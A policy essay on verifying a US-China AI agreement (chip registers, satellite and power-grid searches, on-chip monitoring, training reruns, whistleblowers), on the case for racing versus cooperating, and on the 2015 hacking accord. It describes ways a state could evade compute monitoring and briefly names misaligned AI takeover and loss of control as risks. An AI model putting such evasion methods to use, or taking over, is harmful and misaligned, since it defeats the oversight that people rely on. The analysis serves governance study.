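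Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work. Smuggling adds to the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include these chips, so a register would probably need an American amnesty.

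Chips could also help verify their own location. A server in a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. This fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device can then reply in its place.

### Searching for hidden data centres

Either side can use satellites to look for the other's data centres without its permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts can identify a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites.

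| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that was trying might manage to hide even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it would be difficult.

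Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100s and their cooling use as much power as about 20 American households. They use it day and night, while most businesses use far less when closed. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms were stealing power at thousands of sites. The power company compared the power entering parts of its network with the amount customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by over 80%.

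A cheater can hide chips behind the electricity meter of a much larger user, such as a factory, so inspectors would have to visit in person. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make. The method would miss a site with its own generator, a case Parshall does not address.

The method also suits a government looking for private cheats in its own country better than one checking a rival. If the Chinese state were cheating, its own grid companies would supply the records. Foreign inspectors would want the raw data, which would also show them how much power every military base uses.

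In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that spreading training across many small sites weakens any limit based on size, but that chip registers, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence could together make monitoring possible again. Spreading a project across more sites also makes inspectors more likely to find part of it. If they visit a random 3% of all the places where chips could be, they have a 3% chance of finding a single hidden site but a 95% chance of finding at least one of a hundred.

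### Watching what known chips do

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored data centres. They can easily confirm that a data centre is switched off, but confirming what a running one is doing is much harder, because a server training a banned model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubts.

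Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of recording device that could help.

- *Features inside the chip.* A chip can refuse to run any system software that an agreed authority has not approved, and the approved software can keep a signed log of the chip's work. This would reveal the most, but existing versions are probably hackable, and each country would suspect the other's chipmakers of building in a way round them. Less secure chips might need replacing.
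- *Network taps.* A device between the chips intercepts the data they exchange and compares it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
- *Sensors.* Meters record power use and other physical signals, from which inspectors estimate how much work the chips did. They can be fitted to existing chips, but somebody still has to manufacture and install them, and a cheater may learn to imitate the right signals.

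To let inspectors check a declared training run, a developer would give them the code, the training data and copies of the model saved during training. The inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust and see whether each one produces the next saved copy. They would then add up all the declared computation and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

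Sensors and reruns of a developer's code are poor at catching small violations. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the sensors are accurate to within 3%, the work of 3,000 chips can go undetected. A developer might also invent data and code designed to pass the rerun. Stricter tests would catch more violations but also lead to more false accusations. If an honest country faced a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one over ten years. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation or a temporary pause, before any serious penalty.

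### People who know about a violation

A secret project needs engineers, builders and managers, and any of them might talk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it employs 500 people and each has a 0.5% chance a year of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is 92%. With 50 people, the chance is 22%. A careful government would lower both figures by choosing people who are much less likely to talk.

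The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that each person decides independently. Either government could classify the project, keep most workers ignorant of its purpose and imprison anyone who spoke to a foreigner. A whistleblower programme would therefore need to give people a way to report without going through their own government, and a safe place to go afterwards. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well either method would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal or good at lying they are.

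But these methods need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to set up. Satellites are already in orbit, and a chip register could begin with the sales records of a few companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the devices that monitor data centres to be ready in one to two years, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author wrote a small part of the group's plan.

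One to two years seems optimistic if the devices have to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues give no date, but expect cheaters to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Features inside the chip will probably take longest, since companies have to design them, manufacture the new chips and replace the old ones. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, recommend having teams try to defeat a proposed system, which would give a better idea of when it is ready.

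### How large a hidden project could be

The AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million. That is three times as many as in the largest hidden site Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, though a cheater could divide the chips between several sites. The cheater would also have serious difficulty supplying the power. By Parshall's estimates, 100,000 H100s and their cooling would draw about 160 megawatts, about as much as 130,000 American homes.

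A hidden project's gain depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, well below what frontier models use today. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would pass that limit in about seven hours. If everyone else complied, the cheater could soon have the most capable new model in the world.

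Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would let both countries keep developing AI together in data centres that each can inspect. A hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would then compete with development that uses the other 98.5%. The group calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate assumes that computing power remains the main limit on progress, and a secret improvement in algorithms could make the time much shorter.

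Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the probability of finding a concealed site, because it depends so much on what intelligence agencies can do in secret. The chance grows with time. If searchers had a 10% chance of finding a site each year, they would have a 65% chance over ten years. An agreement under which cheaters gain an advantage slowly, as in Plan A, can therefore work with a lower yearly chance of detection than one that a cheater can exploit within months.

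### What inspection would give away

A model's weights and the methods behind it are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and inspectors who could read them could also steal them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford initiative's main study, discusses this trade-off between transparency and security, and makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

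Inspections could also be automated. Both sides examine a test program in advance. The developer then supplies an encrypted model, the inspectors supply encrypted test questions, and special hardware runs the program and releases only a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic. This hardware, too, is probably hackable, so Baker and colleagues also suggest small computers that the two sides secure jointly.

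Lists of data centres are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues do not think the risk of attack rules out such lists, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This precedent is less reassuring for data centres, because some American strategists openly propose threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. A government that takes this threat seriously will be reluctant to disclose where its data centres are.

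### When dangerous models need fewer chips

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), limits on training can work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit are not dangerous. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. According to figures that Parshall uses, they currently cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, in about two years a capability that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000, which is roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. If an agreement slowed efficiency gains to 50% a year, the same drop would take almost six years.

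The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well. This is far harder to check, because a few researchers with a good idea don't need a large, visible facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including ways to find covert projects and watch high-risk organisations. Many scientists would object to such monitoring even if it worked.

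*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that if training keeps spreading over many sites, it could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to make sure governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. The methods described here could plausibly support this more modest aim, but not a permanent ban.

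### Why military uses are harder to check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but using a finished one for a single military purpose may take very few. For example, a drone can carry the chip that guides it. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing and admit that small systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. A complete register of data centres would reveal little about these small systems.

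Inspectors have even less to count when the promise is to keep humans in control of military decisions. A general could show foreign inspectors a control room where an officer has to approve every strike, and a software update could remove that step the next morning. No known method would let the United States or China verify that the other is keeping such a promise, so compliance depends on each army's own wish to stay in charge of its weapons.

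### What inspectors did under the INF Treaty

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while the other side's inspectors watched. Inspectors could also visit declared sites at short notice. For 13 years, inspectors from each side lived beside a missile plant in the other's country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left it. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine there to tell the two apart.

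*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a similar system for chips. Governments would report the location and serial number of each leading AI chip, and each machine used to make them, to an international body. They could keep the chips only in declared places, such as factories, data centres and storage sites. Inspectors at the gates of a chip factory would do much the same job as those at Votkinsk.

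An AI agreement would be harder to verify than the INF Treaty in other ways too. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one proved a violation, whereas AI chips are legal and useful almost everywhere. Missile development is also easier to detect, because new missiles need flight tests that other countries can observe. And an AI model, unlike a missile, can be copied onto a disk and carried out of the building.

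The treaty's end illustrates the other half of the detection condition. Inspections stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, based on intelligence gathered without inspectors. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. If the accusation was right, the chance of detection, p, was high, but the loss from being caught, L, was too small to deter Russia.

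China was never a party to the INF Treaty and has no comparable experience of hosting American inspectors at its missile plants, although it does admit international inspectors to its chemical plants. The Chinese and American governments could begin with a small test data centre that holds no secrets, where each tries to fool the other's monitoring devices.

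## The case for staying ahead instead of cooperating

Some Americans don't want their country's safety to depend on an agreement with China, because inspectors might miss a hidden AI project. They want the United States to get so far ahead in AI that it doesn't need an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

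### The argument from a lead

The argument has four premises: one side can gain and keep a clear lead, it can use that lead to work on safety, an authoritarian victory would itself be a catastrophe, and China would not keep a promise to hold back.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to do the work of billions of scientists and produce decades of military progress in a few years. He compares the resulting lead to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The two armies were about equal in size, but the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a rival's nuclear submarines. But he doesn't think an American lead is assured, because China had built about as much electricity capacity in a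 decade as the United States has in total, and a spy could pass on the main algorithmic secrets in an hour's phone call. He therefore wants American laboratories to secure their secrets first.

A lead also gives a laboratory time for safety work. A laboratory that cannot control its newest systems might need to stop for six months, or move much of its computing power to safety research. It could do so with a two-year lead and still be ahead, but if the lead were only two months, Aschenbrenner expects it would carry on for fear of being overtaken.

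Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner argues that after an authoritarian victory, obedient robots and software that searches every citizen for signs of dissent would remove that check, perhaps for ever. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants societies that can discover and correct their mistakes.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would fail whatever kind of government China had. If a government took AI seriously enough to fear it, it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who built a few more gained little. If both had agreed to keep none, the first to build a few would have had a huge advantage. He thinks an agreement to hold back superintelligence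 would be as unstable as an agreement to keep no warheads.

Sceptics of the 2026 talks put more weight on China's record. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that a dialogue on AI would probably involve theft of intellectual property. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) found it ironic that Beijing had urged both countries to keep their word while engaging in industrial espionage. Harding was judging Chinese promises in general, not the AI talks. Harding also notes that the United States told its whole delegation to throw away anything they had acquired in China.

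### How the plan looks from Beijing

Aschenbrenner does want a deal with China, but only once the United States is clearly winning. The United States would then offer China the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. The plan still requires China to trust a promise, now from a country it could no longer resist. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and it gives Beijing a reason to refuse the deal or to act before it becomes too weak.

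The plan also gives China more reason to suspect that American talk of safety is a way to keep it permanently weaker. Rules agreed while the United States is ahead could freeze its lead, and the government proposing them already restricts China's access to chips. American policy can also change with the president, as it did when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

It is harder to say how many Chinese officials see safety talks this way. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that China had to choose between self-sufficiency and indefinite American dominance, but this explains China's industrial policy better than its view of a hotline. After the May summit, a centre at Fudan University wrote that the meeting had made the framing of AI issues more pragmatic. Even if Beijing had such suspicions, it still agreed to the incident channel in September.

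### A reply that grants most of the premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin *Against racing to AGI* by accepting much of their opponents' view. They assume that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that every country's security depends on who that is, and that rivals are racing or likely to. They then argue that racing is still against a country's own interest, and revise a table of payoffs as they go. These are the values for one country:

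| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking shows that the benefits of cooperation matter most to the argument, because only they turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Counting the dangers makes a race look worse, but a country still does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the decisive advantage is doubtful, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back, but racing still protects it against a rival that races.

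So the conclusion depends on benefits that the two countries have mostly not yet obtained, and the paper does not estimate how likely they are to cooperate. If its final numbers are taken literally, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. That threshold rises to one in two if mutual restraint is worth 4 instead of 5. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. It argues that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

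### Whether the lead would last and what it would buy

Supporters of racing seem to imagine that AI at a certain level would defeat AI at every lower level. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a decisive advantage may instead require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and that such a gap would be hard to keep. A rival can distil or steal the leader's models, or sabotage the project. AI companies' security is generally rated two or three on a five-point scale, where five means it can withstand attacks by the most capable governments. According to the paper, they probably could not reach four or five within a few months.

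Aschenbrenner agrees about theft, which is why he wants the laboratories locked down. Defenders of a lead can also argue that if AI begins to do AI research by itself, a lead of a few months could quickly become a large gap in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This argument will persuade only readers who already think loss of control is a serious danger.

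The small size of America's current lead is a more immediate problem for the argument. Aschenbrenner calls two years a healthy lead and says two months would leave no margin for safety. America's best public models are probably three to nine months ahead of China's, so the six-month delay in his example would use up most or all of the lead. Because American companies are also racing each other, the United States could use its lead for safety work only if the government made them all slow down together.

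Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead to make AI safer. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, although Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that the government would make safety an important goal. A defender can reply that the objection applies to one administration, and that a later president could use the lead for safety only if the US still had it.

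Even a successful pause for technical research might not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* lists five separate routes to catastrophe:

- A misaligned AI takes over.
- Somebody misuses an AI that obeys them.
- A frightened rival starts a preventive war.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand their decisions to AI until they can't take them back.

Solving alignment removes only misaligned takeover from this list. Addressing the other risks depends partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which nobody can speed up at will. Much safety research also depends on someone being able to stop development or release. For example, finding that a model is dangerous helps little if the laboratory must release it anyway.

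Defenders of staying ahead can reasonably reply that a country with a comfortable lead can stop development more easily than one that is level with its rival. Both sides therefore agree that the ability to stop matters, but disagree about whether a country is more likely to get it by keeping a lead or by making an agreement.

### Whose victory would be a catastrophe

Rendall and colleagues organise their October 2026 paper around three dangers of a race: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of AI whoever came first. The paper shares authors with *Against racing to AGI*, so the two are not independent.

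They accept that fear of a permanent tyranny is reasonable. But an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States too, since obedient robots would remove the same check there. They also doubt that America could gain this monopoly without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable harm.

Someone who wants America to stay ahead can accept that it might become a tyranny and still argue that the danger is smaller there than in China, because American courts and elections still work. The case for racing then depends on how much it reduces the risk of tyranny and how much it increases the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises America's chance of winning from 70% to 85%, and that the chance of lasting tyranny is 50% if China wins and 10% if America wins. Racing then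 lowers the overall chance of lasting tyranny from 22% to 16%. If losing control of AI would be just as bad as lasting tyranny, racing does more harm than good if it raises the chance of losing control by more than about six percentage points.

Rendall and colleagues also assume that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, so an American race to beat China could provoke it to start racing. If Beijing were already racing in secret, this risk would mostly disappear, and the case for seeking a lead would be stronger.

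### A promise about hacking

The claim that China would not keep its promises is easier to test, because China made a fairly specific one in 2015. On 25 September, President Obama announced, with President Xi beside him, that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. According to Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said*, the agreement did not cover spying for national security, which suited both countries. The Carnegie Endowment notes that no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between commercial and national security spying. The two governments also planned to meet twice a year to review how well each answered the other's requests for help.

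*A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai's brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how China made the promise under pressure. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that the United States was ready to impose sanctions, which would have overshadowed Xi's visit to Washington. Beijing sent a senior Party official to negotiate.

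The main measurements come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, which followed 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it counted 262 successful network break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. The number of break-ins active in a month fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, the number had already fallen to just over 30 by early 2015 and around two dozen just before the agreement, so roughly two thirds of the fall came before it.

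FireEye gave several explanations for the decline, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. It described the agreement as one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies after the agreement.

The figures are also an imperfect measure of whether China kept its word. They cover only what FireEye could see, and more skilful hackers may have escaped notice. They also count all break-ins, whereas the agreement banned only theft for commercial gain. Copying navigation software from an American company, for example, would have broken the agreement if done for a Chinese manufacturer but not if done for the Chinese navy.

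By 2018 observers disagreed about whether the agreement still held. In March the Trump administration, which was preparing tariffs on China, concluded that Chinese hackers were still stealing trade secrets, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*. In April CNAS (2018) found fairly little evidence of blatant violations, but noted that the agreement's vague terms made violations hard to prove. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He said its behaviour had worsened over the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*, but Reuters reported that he also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. Any restraint the agreement produced therefore lasted two to three years.

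Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the agreement's end. Beijing may never have meant to stop hacking, and may have used the agreement to win credit for moving the work from noisy army hackers to more careful ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have held back until the trade dispute left it with little to gain from restraint. In either case, China's behaviour depended on what it expected to gain and lose. This is more consistent with the rule that cheating must bring no advantage than with the claim that China breaks every promise.

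The 2015 agreement on hacking is only modestly encouraging for an agreement on AI. Hackers leave traces on their victims' networks, where a private company can find them, while a secret training run leaves most of its traces inside the cheater's own country. A secret AI project could also bring much larger gains than stolen trade secrets. The 2015 agreement suggests that narrow promises can work when outsiders can observe compliance and both sides believe violations will be punished, but it gives little reason to rely on an unverified promise to stop training.

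### How coordination could add to the danger

Blumenthal's fear of theft is one reason talks might do harm. If an hour's conversation can convey the main secrets of AGI, as Aschenbrenner says, one careless answer from an engineer could shorten America's lead. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that inspections can also reveal more than either side intends. However, both Aschenbrenner and *Against racing to AGI* say that Chinese spies could probably steal such secrets already. If so, a supervised meeting about test procedures adds little to the danger, and better security at the laboratories would prevent more leaks than cancelling the meeting.

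An agreement can also make people feel safer than they are. When Obama and Xi announced their cybersecurity agreement, an expert named Healey warned in eWeek's *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes* that the danger is "you think you have done something". The incident channel could have this effect if Congress delayed rules on testing because Washington and Beijing were now talking, or if an army kept a risky automated system in service because it expected to use the line to explain any accident. A channel that prevented a tenth of accidents would do more harm than good if it led governments to abandon precautions that prevent a fifth of them. Regular public tests of the line would help, because governments would find it hard to mistake a failed test for progress.

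The worst harm cooperation could do is help the two governments entrench their power over everyone else. The chip registers and inspections that enforce a treaty on AI training could also let Washington and Beijing keep AI from other countries, or from critics and political rivals at home. If each also agreed not to interfere in the other's affairs, neither would help people the other oppressed.

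Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would let the Chinese Communist Party make its rule permanent, yet the deal he proposes would share the benefits of superintelligence with the Party and guarantee it freedom from outside interference. The deal might prevent a worldwide tyranny, but it might also make the Party's rule in China harder to end.

This danger depends heavily on the kind of coordination. A joint monopoly on advanced AI could give both governments much more power over their citizens, while a hotline would give them none. Publishing the rules, giving other countries a share in enforcement and setting an expiry date would reduce the danger, though two governments determined to stay in power could ignore all three safeguards. Secrecy makes abuse harder to notice, so protecting AI secrets from a rival conflicts somewhat with letting the public see what inspectors are doing.

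### Positions in between

Few people favor only staying ahead or only cooperating, and in the United States the disagreement does not follow party lines. Politicians can support talks without deciding who would win a race. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, both told Semafor that they were open to talks, though Kim wanted to see the details first.

When Treasury Secretary Bessent described the planned talks in May, he insisted that America was "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI, and he later said its laboratories had to keep that lead. His remarks fit the position that the United States can safely talk because it is ahead. This position assumes, as Aschenbrenner does, that the lead is real and worth keeping. It also assumes, as supporters of cooperation do, that China will keep at least a narrow promise that serves its own interests, such as keeping powerful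 models away from criminals.

A lead makes talks safer for the leader but less attractive to the follower, who may refuse rules that would keep it behind. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of missiles. If Bessent's approach is right, talks should become harder as China closes the gap, but the Cold War example suggests that limits on AI might become easier to agree on.

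Rendall and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's doubts about limits on AI development, partly because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. But they do not think an American victory would keep AI under control. They would rather have American researchers share their alignment methods with China, even if China promises nothing in return, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States would have to choose methods that do more for safety than for China's capabilities. They also want existing international forums on AI safety to admit Chinese experts.
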